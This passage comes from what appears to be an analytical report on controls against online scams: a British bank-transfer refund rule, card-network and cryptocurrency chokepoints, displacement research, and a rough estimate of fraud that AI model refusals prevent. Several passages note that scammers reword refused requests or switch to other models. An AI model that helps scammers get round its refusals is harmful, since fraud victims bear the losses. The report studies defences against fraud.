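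The real firms followed this pattern. As a share of the value of payments they received, the firms with the worst records had taken in 25 to 40 times as much fraud as those with the best. The five worst cut their fraud rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some did not improve. If scammers had simply become less active, or the public more alert, fraud would more likely have fallen by similar proportions at all the firms.

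The same was true of the firms whose customers sent the money. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

Interviews support this explanation. One firm outside the voluntary code expected the rule to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new detection models and a system for holding suspicious payments, and the firm called its potential losses "the main driver behind the investment". A bank that had already been refunding customers said it hardly changed its plans for outgoing payments. But it made major changes to catch mules, because it now had to pay half the refund when a mule used one of its accounts. It said it would not have made those changes at that time without the rule.

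The PSR had also begun publishing fraud rankings in October 2023, but these seem to have made little difference. Most interviewees did not mention the rankings until prompted, and low-ranked firms did not lose noticeably more customers.

The worst firms might have improved most for other reasons. A very bad record is partly bad luck, which tends not to last. For example, a gang may have exploited a weakness at one firm and then moved on. Firms with poor controls also had easier improvements left to make, and regulators were already pressing them to catch mules. Some may have adopted the payee name check around the same time. Luck alone is unlikely to explain cuts of more than half at all five firms, but the pattern doesn't show how much of the £73 million fall was due to the rule. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was responsible "at least partially".

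### Payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges

A scammer can avoid the stricter controls by choosing a kind of payment that firms don't have to refund. Consumers' losses on transfers abroad were steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million from 2023 to 2025.

The rise in transfers abroad looks more like displacement, because it began while firms were preparing for the rule. Cryptocurrency losses were already growing in 2023 and grew faster during the transition. They fell slightly once the rule was in force, although the number of cases kept rising. The cryptocurrency figures are rough, because Frontier Economics scaled them up from 13 firms that handle a little over half of the market.

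If the rule caused the entire £39 million increase in losses on transfers abroad, the net reduction would be

£73 million − £39 million = £34 million

That is a little under half of the gross reduction. If the rule caused none of the increase, the net reduction would be the full £73 million. Subtracting the rise in cryptocurrency losses as well would count much of that rise twice, because many firms had included those payments in the data behind the £73 million, which already lowered that figure. Other firms had left them out, so the calculation omits some displacement to cryptocurrency.

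Scams using transfers between two accounts at the same firm also increased, from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though losses grew much more slowly. By contrast, losses to unauthorised fraud, in which criminals use stolen card or account details, fell only slightly, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025.

Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought scammers had changed their methods in response to the new controls. One said that when a firm changes its system, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". Firms' own priorities may also have contributed, since several smaller firms had moved staff and money from fighting other kinds of fraud to fighting the kind they now had to refund. But many firms said their new monitoring helped against every kind.

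### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Frontier Economics compared the fall in losses with the firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting. The comparison leaves out refunds, which move a loss from the victim to the firms without reducing it.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Extra costs to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
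| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in losses on transfers abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

The £18 million figure is based on the assumption that scams that victims are slow to report fell by the same 21% as the others. Frontier Economics considers this plausible because such scams tend to be large, which gives firms more reason to prevent them. But firms don't have to refund many investment losses, so their incentive may be weaker than the size of the losses suggests.

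Frontier Economics' calculation assumes that, without the rule, losses would have stayed at their 2023 level. It expects that they would have grown, as people made more payments online and scammers gained better AI tools, so it thinks the true net benefit is positive. UK Finance also blames AI for the growth in fraud, saying it has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. RUSI notes that Britain's national fraud-reporting service recorded a 370% increase in reports that identified AI as an enabler. Like the FBI's label, that figure depends on victims noticing and mentioning AI.

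The argument holds even if losses would have grown only slightly without the rule. Measured losses were about £350 million a year before the rule, so growth of just over 1% would raise the bottom of the range from −£4 million to zero. The value of Faster Payments also grew during the evaluation, and losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. If scam losses would otherwise have kept pace with payments, the rule would have cut them by closer to a third than a fifth.

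The sum also omits the costs to consumers of delayed payments and other inconvenience, which the PSR estimated at £6 million to £25 million a year before the rule took effect. Including them would change the final range to between −£29 million and +£2 million. Frontier Economics found that firms had stopped or questioned more payments, especially to cryptocurrency firms and foreign accounts, but saw no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. If fraud would have grown by about 8% without the rule, that would more than offset even the −£29 million.

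The calculation also leaves out distress. Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams in the rule's first year than in a year at the 2023 rate, and 85% of victims in a PSR survey described long-term effects. If the same share applies to the scams avoided, about 29,600 people a year avoid lasting emotional harm. Valuing that at even £1,000 each would add almost £30 million to the benefits, although the 8,700 additional cases involving transfers abroad would offset some of this gain.

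In total, firms paid about as much in refunds as before, because higher refund rates offset the fall in fraud. For most firms, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. Banks argue that the online platforms and phone carriers where most scams begin should do much more to prevent them.

### Careless customers and false claims

Critics of mandatory refunds warn of *moral hazard*, people's tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. One firm told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace would no longer bother to check the seller. The £100 deduction and the exception for gross negligence are meant to discourage this, but many banks choose not to make the deduction.

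The refund rule can't make people careless if they don't know about it, and only 24% of consumers did in the PSR's January 2025 survey. About half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. Awareness may grow, however, as more people receive refunds. Among people who had been refunded before, 53% were confident of getting their money back after another scam, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

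Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution over the rule's first 18 months and 2% in early 2026. The PSR points to these figures, but they are weak evidence that customers are careful, because firms must prove gross negligence. One firm said the standard was so high that it had never rejected a claim on that ground. Firms also did not record such rejections before the rule, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

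Repeat claims are more informative. The share of claims from previous claimants was rising before October 2024 and did not rise faster afterwards. Frontier Economics could detect repeat claims only when a customer went to the same firm, but that limitation applied before and after the rule.

Moral hazard, if it exists, is most likely to appear in small purchases, where customers have the least to lose by being careless. Purchase-scam payments increased by more than 10% after the rule took effect, which is consistent with moral hazard. It is also consistent with scammers shifting to payments too small to trigger an alarm, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Any added carelessness would have increased recorded losses, so the 21% fall in losses already includes its effect.

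Some customers may invent a scam to get a refund. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as proven lies, but proof is hard to find in five days. Suspected cases at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600 after the rule. Their value rose much less, from £2.4 million to £2.8 million a quarter, and medium-sized and large firms outside the old voluntary code accounted for the entire increase. Even if every suspicion was correct, the additional false claims at these firms came to about £1.6 million a year, which is small compared with the £73 million fall in losses. False claims that no one suspected would add an unknown amount.

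A customer can also make an honest claim for something that was not a scam. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, firms rejected another £16 of claims as ordinary disputes with sellers. Some firms fear that customers are using the rule to get refunds for disappointing purchases. Consumer groups and fraud investigators worry that firms dismiss real scams as disputes, especially when a rogue builder has taken money at the door.

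## Card networks and cryptocurrency: closing the routes by which scammers are paid

A scammer needs a mule account to take bank transfers, or a bank willing to accept him as a merchant to take card payments. The idea that payment is the best chokepoint comes from research on banks that serve merchants, published more than a decade before ChatGPT. The research covered sellers who advertised pills, replica watches and pirated software through spam email. Unlike investment scammers, most of these sellers delivered what they sold, but they also had to collect money from strangers.

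### Test purchases and three banks

A card payment involves two banks. The *issuing bank* gave the customer the card, and the *acquiring bank* collects the money for the seller. Visa or Mastercard connects the two. If customers dispute their payments and the seller has disappeared, the acquiring bank bears the cost, which is why many banks refuse risky businesses.

In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods from shops advertised in spam to find out which banks handled the payments (*Click Trajectories*). They first collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and visited the sites. By comparing the pages, they traced the shops to 45 *affiliate programs*, businesses that run the shop and take the payments while independent spammers find customers for a commission. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. For the 76 that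 were authorized, the card issuer's records identified the acquiring bank.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 test purchases. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam. This figure doesn't measure their share of sales, and it assumes that all the sites in a program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

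Domain registrations were also concentrated, with one Russian company handling almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain within minutes, often for less than a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks, because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all had to approve it. Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days.

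Losing an account could also cost a seller money already earned. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes. A seller taking in $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held by the bank, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account because the seller broke the rules.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In late 2011, companies whose products the spammers were copying began to test the idea by making purchases, identifying the acquiring banks through the card networks, and complaining. The networks could fine a bank that kept serving the seller. For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years, made 429 successful purchases, and obtained records of about 170 complaints.

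They looked at what each program did after one of its merchant accounts disappeared from their purchases:

| Next purchase from the program | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Programs that drew complaints were much more likely to move to another bank, but hardly more likely to stop taking payments altogether. A program that changed banks still lost sales during the move and probably lost its held-back revenue, which could exceed $1 million.

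The results were stronger for pirated software. Of the software accounts that received a complaint, 38% had no successor, compared with 18% of those that received none. Only 16 software accounts had received complaints, so chance could explain that gap. The sellers' messages are better evidence. One program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that every software program had closed.

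McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of one software manufacturer, which pursued all the programs and complained about each new account they opened. As a result, even banks that specialized in risky customers had no reason to accept the programs. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and most pharmacies found another bank.

The pharmacies also tried to avoid detection. Some telephoned customers or demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. One spammer said only about 10% of his orders were now going through. In 2010, nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 almost 70% were disguised as something else, such as groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

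Neither study measured total sales, so the net reduction is unknown. Some sellers tried to replace cards with PayPal or Bitcoin, but by all accounts they failed because customers wanted to pay by card. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against payments also limited paid services that knock websites offline. These results come from a time when few customers could pay in cryptocurrency.

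### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

Card networks have also made the cards themselves harder to abuse, which led to a well-known displacement of fraud to online purchases. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes a copy useless in a chip reader. The chip does not protect online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number.

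In October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases, including online ones, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

The rise was larger than the fall, but online shopping was growing, so some of the increase would have happened without the chips. The totals don't show how much. If remote fraud would have grown by 15% anyway, or about $0.5 billion, the other $0.7 billion of the rise was displacement and the net reduction was only about $0.1 billion. If it would have grown by 25%, the net reduction was about $0.45 billion.

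Chips stop criminals from copying cards, but scammers can still trick cardholders into giving up their card numbers, for example with a fake delivery notice written with a chatbot.

### How much scammers take in cryptocurrency

A scammer who accepts cryptocurrency doesn't need an acquiring bank. Anyone can create a wallet in seconds, and no bank can reverse the payment. In 2025 Americans reported losing $11.37 billion in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, according to the FBI. That was 22% more than in 2024 and 54% of all reported losses.

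The share was even higher for scams that victims linked to AI. Complaints that the FBI labeled as involving both AI and cryptocurrency accounted for $742 million, or 83% of all AI-related losses. Some of that money may have moved in other ways, because the FBI applies its cryptocurrency label as loosely as its AI label, to any complaint with "some reference to virtual currency". But a payment control that didn't cover cryptocurrency would probably miss most of the reported losses from AI-related scams.

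Most people don't own cryptocurrency, so a scammer usually has to get the victim to buy some. The victim can open an account at a legitimate exchange, as growing numbers of British victims have done, or put cash into a *kiosk*, a machine like an ATM that sells cryptocurrency. The exchange can check whether the destination wallet has been linked to fraud, but it can't recall the money once it reaches the scammer's wallet.

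The gang then moves the money through a series of wallets to hide where it came from. It often uses a *stablecoin*, a token designed to keep the same value as a currency, usually the dollar. USDT, issued by the company Tether, is the stablecoin that matters most in these scams.

To spend the money, the gang needs someone who will exchange USDT for cash or bank deposits without asking where it came from. It can find launderers on a *guarantee market*, a set of channels on the messaging service Telegram where criminals trade. The market's operator holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. Vendors there also sell stolen personal data and deepfake tools.

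Guarantee markets look like a chokepoint because thousands of vendors depend on a few of them. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) cites a count of more than 4,600 vendors on a single market.

### Where the trade went after Huione Guarantee closed

The largest of these markets was Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian financial group Huione. In May 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut the group off from American banks and Telegram removed the market's channels. The market then closed. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments into the market's wallets fell to "negligible levels", according to CryptoRank. The gross reduction was therefore close to 100%.

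Much of the trade moved elsewhere almost immediately after Telegram's bans. Huione had bought 30% of another market, Tudou Guarantee, five months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026), and it now told its vendors to go there. Tudou's user numbers soon doubled (Security Affairs, *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions*). Huione's payment service also stayed open, and TRM Labs, another tracing company, found that its volume rose by 50% after the bans, as reported by CryptoRank.

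Telegram had also banned channels belonging to a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, but Xinbi rebuilt them. Its daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December 2025, according to TRM Labs figures cited in *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (Muncaster, 2026). When Tudou stopped handling transactions in its public groups in January 2026, three smaller markets each announced that it had acquired Tudou. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* found that much of the trading went to Xinbi instead.

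These movements suggest that closing Huione Guarantee produced a small net reduction, if any. Reported American cryptocurrency losses rose in 2025, which doesn't suggest a large reduction either, though the annual total includes the four months before the closure.

The size of the trade is less certain than its trend. Blockchain records are public but don't identify wallet owners, so a tracing company has to decide which wallets belong to a market. Elliptic puts Xinbi's lifetime transactions at $24 billion and TRM Labs at $36 billion. Neither figure measures victims' total losses, because the same stolen dollar can pass through a market several times and some payments are for services such as deepfake software.

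Tracing companies also have a commercial interest in reporting larger totals, which make the data they sell to banks and governments seem more necessary. Elliptic issued a press release about the FBI's use of its work against Huione in June 2026. The finding that vendors moved is more credible than the totals, because Elliptic's research had prompted Telegram's bans and the moves make those bans look less successful.

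Tom Robinson, Elliptic's founder, told The Hacker News that Telegram had taken no further action against guarantee markets after closing Huione's. By contrast, the software manufacturer in *Priceless* pursued each replacement account until banks no longer wanted the business. If a host acts only once, a guarantee market can recover, as the pharmacies did.

### The action against Xinbi in September 2026

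On September 9, 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Xinbi market and the companies behind its payment app and an encrypted messaging app. The department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* describes the action as coordinated with the Justice Department, which obtained a warrant to seize the market's Telegram channels. The government also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. Xinbi's main channel disappeared the same day.

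Closing a market may not put its vendors out of business. Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026) describes one vendor, a Chinese-speaking group that sells phishing and money-laundering services. The group worked on a market called Dabai Guarantee for about a year before moving to another, Xinbi, around May 2026. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) explains that vendors can use only one of these markets at a time, and that the group closed its old shop before opening the new one. The group also traded in at least 100 Telegram usernames, which would make it easier to reappear after a ban.

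Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very difficult. Whether the trade shrinks will also depend on the other markets. If the authorities leave those alone, Xinbi's vendors will have other places to sell, as Huione's and Tudou's vendors did.

### Freezing stablecoins and seizing bitcoin

Stablecoins such as USDT have an issuer that can stop payments. Tether, which issues USDT, can block a wallet from sending it, much as a bank freezes an account, wherever the owner lives. When a gang chooses USDT for its stable price, investigators can therefore ask Tether to freeze the gang's wallet, an option they don't have with bitcoin because it has no issuer.

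In one large case, investigators traced money stolen from more than 430 suspected victims through a network of wallets. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) asked a court to give the government ownership of 225 million USDT, worth about $225 million, or about 2% of the cryptocurrency losses Americans reported in 2025.

Most seizures are much smaller. Fortune (2025) reported that a US Secret Service team specializing in digital financial crime had seized nearly $400 million over a decade. That is less than 4% of one year's reported losses. Scammers move money quickly, and a freeze secures only what is still in the wallet, so investigators need victims to report early.

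A freeze can also lead criminals to switch to another tool. After Tether froze Xinbi's wallets, the market announced that it would move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. The switch may still make business harder for Xinbi's vendors. If fewer launderers and customers accept USDD, vendors will have to convert it, and each conversion adds cost and another chance of detection.

The largest seizure was of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion. American prosecutors asked a court to order the coins forfeited in October 2025, when they charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labor. The government already controlled the coins, which was necessary because nobody can freeze bitcoin without its private keys.

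The seized bitcoin was worth more than all the cryptocurrency losses Americans reported in 2025, but its value does not measure how much fraud the seizure prevented. Blockchain analysts matched the coins to a hoard that had left a bitcoin-mining business in 2020, so the gangs had been operating without that money for years. The seizure may eventually compensate victims and deter other compound owners, but it came too late in 2025 for that year's loss figures to show whether scams declined.

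Tracing may prevent more fraud when investigators use it to find people who are still paying than when they use it to recover money already sent. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, which warns victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That figure is the bureau's estimate of what people would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe.

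### Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks

Cryptocurrency kiosks are a small part of the problem, but their losses fall heavily on older people. Reported losses involving kiosks were $389 million in 2025, up 58% from the year before, and people aged 60 or over lost $257 million of that. In a typical case, a caller tells the victim to withdraw cash, directs them to a kiosk and stays on the phone while they deposit it.

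Daily limits on cryptocurrency kiosk transactions slow payments to scammers. Since January 2024, California has capped these transactions at $1,000 per customer per day. A victim asked for $20,000 would need to visit on 20 different days, which gives relatives or a bank time to notice. The scammer can respond by sending the victim to machines run by several companies, or by asking for another kind of payment.

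California has about 12% of the country's people and, according to the FBI, had 18% of its reported cryptocurrency losses in 2025, but only 6% of the losses in complaints involving kiosks. An effective cap would produce this pattern, but California could also have fewer kiosks for its size, or its residents could already have been more used to online exchanges. The 2025 figures alone can't separate these explanations. California's high share of cryptocurrency losses does not suggest that the cap reduced fraud overall.

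The average loss in California's kiosk complaints was about $24,600, far above the daily limit. Some victims may have returned to the machines for weeks. Others probably lost most of the money through other types of payment, which the FBI includes in the total loss for any complaint that involves a kiosk.

Limits on cryptocurrency kiosks don't stop a scammer who has persuaded someone to withdraw cash from sending a courier instead. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collected gold from victims, with losses of $312 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. These cases don't show that kiosk limits led scammers to use couriers.

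## Comparing the layers: how much fraud is prevented and how much moves

If a limit on kiosk deposits leads a scammer to send a courier for the cash, kiosk losses fall but the victim loses as much as before. Any control can fail this way, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of how much fraud each one moves as well as how much it stops.

### What criminologists found in streets and buildings

Most research on displacement concerns crimes such as burglary, car theft and vandalism. The usual starting point is Guerette and Bowers' review. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a chapter of Guerette's guide, gives its results for each form:

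| What changes | Example in online fraud | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Advertisements blocked in Taiwan run in Brazil | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | A gang moves from investment to romance scams | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Scammers pick customers of a less careful bank | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | A banned user opens an account with another chatbot | 49 | 22% | 12% |
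| Time | A gang waits for a crackdown to end | 31 | 36% | 16% |

*The examples are additions. The figures are from Guerette and Bowers' review.*

Researchers checked whether offenders moved to other places more than five times as often as they checked whether offenders changed methods. Changing methods is often the easiest response online, so the review is least useful on the kind of displacement that matters most for online scams.

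The review's overall displacement rate, 26%, is the share of examinations that found signs of displacement, so a project that moved 5% of burglaries counts the same as one that moved 90%. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime displaced to other places with the reduction in crime. In those, the displaced amount tended to be smaller. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls the percentages a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs.

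*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, notes that four studies of crackdowns on drug trafficking found displacement. Drug trafficking is a business with suppliers and customers, so it may be a better guide to organized fraud than vandalism is.

### Whether the findings carry over to online fraud

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is more likely when offenders are highly motivated, know other ways to offend and have other opportunities nearby. Scam gangs fit this description well, since they scam for a living.

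Online, two options are "close by" if switching between them takes little time, money and skill. Switching from a Chinese domain name to a Russian one was easy, and spammers moved from .cn to .ru within weeks. Getting a new merchant account was much harder, and some sellers of pirated software seem to have given up. The theory therefore applies online too, but it predicts more displacement for domain names, phone numbers and chatbot accounts than for bank relationships.

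Offenders can also get around a control without moving elsewhere, which *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) calls *adaptation*. Rewording a refused request is adaptation, while taking it to another company's model is displacement. Both reduce the amount of fraud prevented, but an AI company can find the reworded request in its own records and cannot see the other company's records.

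In 2003, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *e-crime solutions and crime displacement* applied displacement theory to computer crime, though there was no evidence then to test it. The paper listed a sixth form of displacement, in which new offenders replace those the police remove. It also predicted that transaction thresholds would lead criminals to commit many small thefts, a tactic British payment firms later reported.

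Fraud does not always move, however. The same paper describes a Canadian study of a rise in counterfeit credit cards in the early 1990s. The study found that the people making fake cards and the people altering stolen ones were different groups with different skills, so the rise did not come from one group switching methods. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no sign that other crimes had replaced it. Lack of skill and contacts seems to keep some criminals from switching. AI could weaken that barrier if a chatbot can teach a scammer an unfamiliar fraud or write in a language he does not know.

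### A takedown with worldwide measurements

The best measurements of displacement online come from *distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks* rather than fraud. In these attacks, many computers flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called *booters* sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating.

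*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80% to 90% less traffic. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most. Another 13 seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) had also found only a temporary fall after the FBI took down 15 booters in 2018.

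The fall in traffic to the returning sites resembles a gross reduction. The fall in attacks is closer to a net reduction, because Vu and colleagues' data included attacks through booters the FBI had not seized. A drop of 20% to 40% for six weeks equals only about 2% to 5% of a year's attacks. The takedown also had some effects that these counts don't measure. Users said they felt less safe, and some operators left the business.

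Vu and colleagues also describe a measure that seems to have worked for longer. For six months from December 2017, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers of DDoS services are young and wrongly believe that the services are legal. Scammers know that they are committing a crime, so a warning would probably deter fewer of them.

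Researchers can count DDoS attacks because the traffic crosses networks they monitor. Most scam losses become known only if victims report them, and those reports are spread across different banks, regulators and police forces.

### How much fraud Britain's refund rule may have moved

To compare controls of different sizes, it helps to express displacement as a share of the gross reduction:

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − share displaced)

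Britain's refund rule for bank transfers is the only control covered here with losses recorded both for the payments it targets and for a likely alternative. Losses on the targeted transfers fell by £73 million a year, and losses on transfers abroad rose by £39 million. If the rule caused the entire rise, the share displaced was

39 ÷ 73 ≈ 53%

and the net reduction was £34 million. Counting the assumed £18 million fall in late-reported scams would reduce the share displaced to

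39 ÷ (73 + 18) ≈ 43%

and leave a net reduction of £52 million.

Given the measured losses, these percentages are upper limits for displacement to foreign accounts. Total displacement could be higher, because some scammers may have moved to cryptocurrency or to frauds outside the data. Frontier Economics dated domestic losses by when the victim paid, but its source for transfers abroad dated them by when the claim was recorded. Some of the £39 million may therefore come from payments made before the rule, while later payments abroad may still be unreported. Frontier Economics concluded that it could not estimate how much of the rise the rule had caused.

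The formula also shows how much displacement would cancel the rule's financial benefit. The rule cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. With a gross reduction of £91 million, it costs more than it saves once the share displaced exceeds 52% at the lower cost or 38% at the higher. The 43% estimate falls between these thresholds, so the rule roughly breaks even, assuming that it caused the whole rise in transfers abroad and that fraud would not have grown without it.

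### Why the other controls have no comparable figure

Calculating the share of fraud displaced requires data on losses in the targeted channel and in the channels scammers might use instead, plus some estimate of what losses would have been without the control. At least one of these is missing for each of the other controls.

For domain names, the .cn case comes closest to showing how much fraud is prevented and how much moves. The total volume of spam did not change, which implies that nearly all of it moved. But spam volume doesn't measure victims' losses, and nobody knows whether victims paid less to sites with .ru names.

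For advertisements, Meta probably has the data to calculate the missing figure, which is the share of spending displaced when a country requires verification. It could compare the same advertisers' spending before and after the requirement, but it would need reports from victims to convert that share into losses.

In Finland, losses to fake technical support calls almost disappeared, but nobody traced what the callers did next. They might have switched to a different pretext, started calling people in Sweden, or stopped, and the national fraud total is too large to show which.

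Cryptocurrency is easier to follow, and tracing companies saw rival markets grow after Huione Guarantee closed. But the trade on these markets doesn't measure victims' losses.

Refusals are the hardest to assess, because even their gross reduction is unknown.

### A rough estimate for refusals

A simple calculation can still show what the amount of fraud prevented by refusals depends on:

losses prevented = *L* × *m* × *r* × *s*

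Here *L* is the losses that scammers could not have caused without AI, *m* is the share of those scammers who use models that refuse, *r* is the share of their requests that the models refuse, and *s* is the share of refused scammers who do not switch to another model. Because *L* leaves out scams that people could have run by hand, the result is an estimate of the net reduction in losses.

The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related losses can stand in for *L*, although the true figure could be much higher or lower. The other three values are illustrative assumptions: 50% of the scammers use models that refuse, the models refuse 70% of their requests, and 20% of refused scammers do not switch.

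$893 million × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ $63 million

That is 7% of the AI-related losses and 0.3% of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Changing one value at a time gives very different answers:

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in which AI was decisive | $893 million | $89 million to $6.3 billion | $6 million to $441 million |
| Scammers on models that refuse | 50% | 25% to 90% | $31 million to $113 million |
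| Requests refused | 70% | 30% to 95% | $27 million to $85 million |
| Refused scammers who do not switch | 20% | 5% to 50% | $16 million to $156 million |

*The low figure for losses assumes that AI was decisive in a tenth of the FBI's total. The high figure is the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of AI-enabled fraud.*

Of the three assumptions, the share of scammers who do not switch matters most. A 10% increase in any input raises the result by 10%, but this share has the widest plausible range. AI companies also have the least control over it, because it depends on which other models are available. The amount of loss in which AI is decisive is even more uncertain.

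The calculation also leaves out repeat attempts after a refusal. If each scammer made five independent attempts, all five would fail only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the estimate would drop to $15 million. Blocking an account after several refused requests could therefore prevent more fraud than a modest improvement in the refusal rate.

The scammers a model refuses may also differ from other scammers. Those who depend most on AI have the strongest reason to find a lenient model, which would make *s* smaller for the costliest scams. AI companies could estimate *s* by comparing lists of banned accounts and counting how many of the same people appear at another company, but they would miss anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer.

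Britain's refund rule reduced measured losses by 21%, or by about 10% to 12% after subtracting the most that could have moved to foreign accounts. That result is based on recorded losses, while the similar 7% figure for refusals is the product of three guesses and a poorly defined total.

### The controls side by side

Prevented losses are only one basis for comparing controls. A control may work very well against a small share of scams, or cover most scams but be easy to avoid.

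| Control | Scams it can reach | What the firm can see | Cost of switching for the scammer | Burden on honest users | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and bans by AI companies | Those that use a model run by a company | Prompts, replies and account details, but rarely payments | Low for text, uncertain for live calls | Refused requests for ordinary letters and emails | Weak: tests of models, no losses |
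| Registrars and registries | Those that need their own domain name | The name, the buyer's details and other names on the account | Very low: often a few dollars and a few minutes | Higher prices, or a website offline by mistake | Fair: counts before and after rule changes, no losses |
| Advertising networks | Those that buy advertisements | The advertisement, the advertiser, the audience and complaints | Low if other countries have no checks | Identity checks, delays and wrongful bans | Fair: company tests and government counts |
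| Phone carriers | Those that use calls or SMS | Numbers, routes and calling patterns | Low: other numbers or messaging apps | Missed calls from travelers and businesses | Mixed: one very large fall, no comparison country |
| Banks | Those paid by bank transfer | The customer's history and the receiving account | Moderate: the victim must pay by another route | Held payments and intrusive questions | Best: losses by date and differences between firms |
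| Card networks | Those paid by card | The merchant, its bank and disputed payments | High: days or weeks, and often lost revenue | Small or unusual businesses refused an account | Fair: test purchases, but more than a decade old |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges, kiosks and stablecoin issuers | Those paid in cryptocurrency | Customers at the point of purchase, and links between wallets | Low between markets, higher if the victim is new to cryptocurrency | Limits on purchases and frozen funds | Weak: tracing, seizures and state comparisons |

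*The ratings of cost and evidence are judgments based on the cases, not measurements.*

Banks have the best evidence partly because they record losses, which most other firms never see. This doesn't mean that bank controls prevent the most fraud. A registrar's work could save victims a lot of money without anyone being able to measure it.

Even a perfect control can stop only the scams that pass through it. According to regulators' figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of British APP fraud cases start on online platforms, but those cases account for only 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of the money. If advertising networks blocked every scam advertisement in Britain and no scammer found another route, losses would fall by less than 30%, because the platform figure also includes private messages and free listings. Banks can act on all of these scams,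 but only at the last moment, when the victim is already convinced.

### AI-made documents and faces

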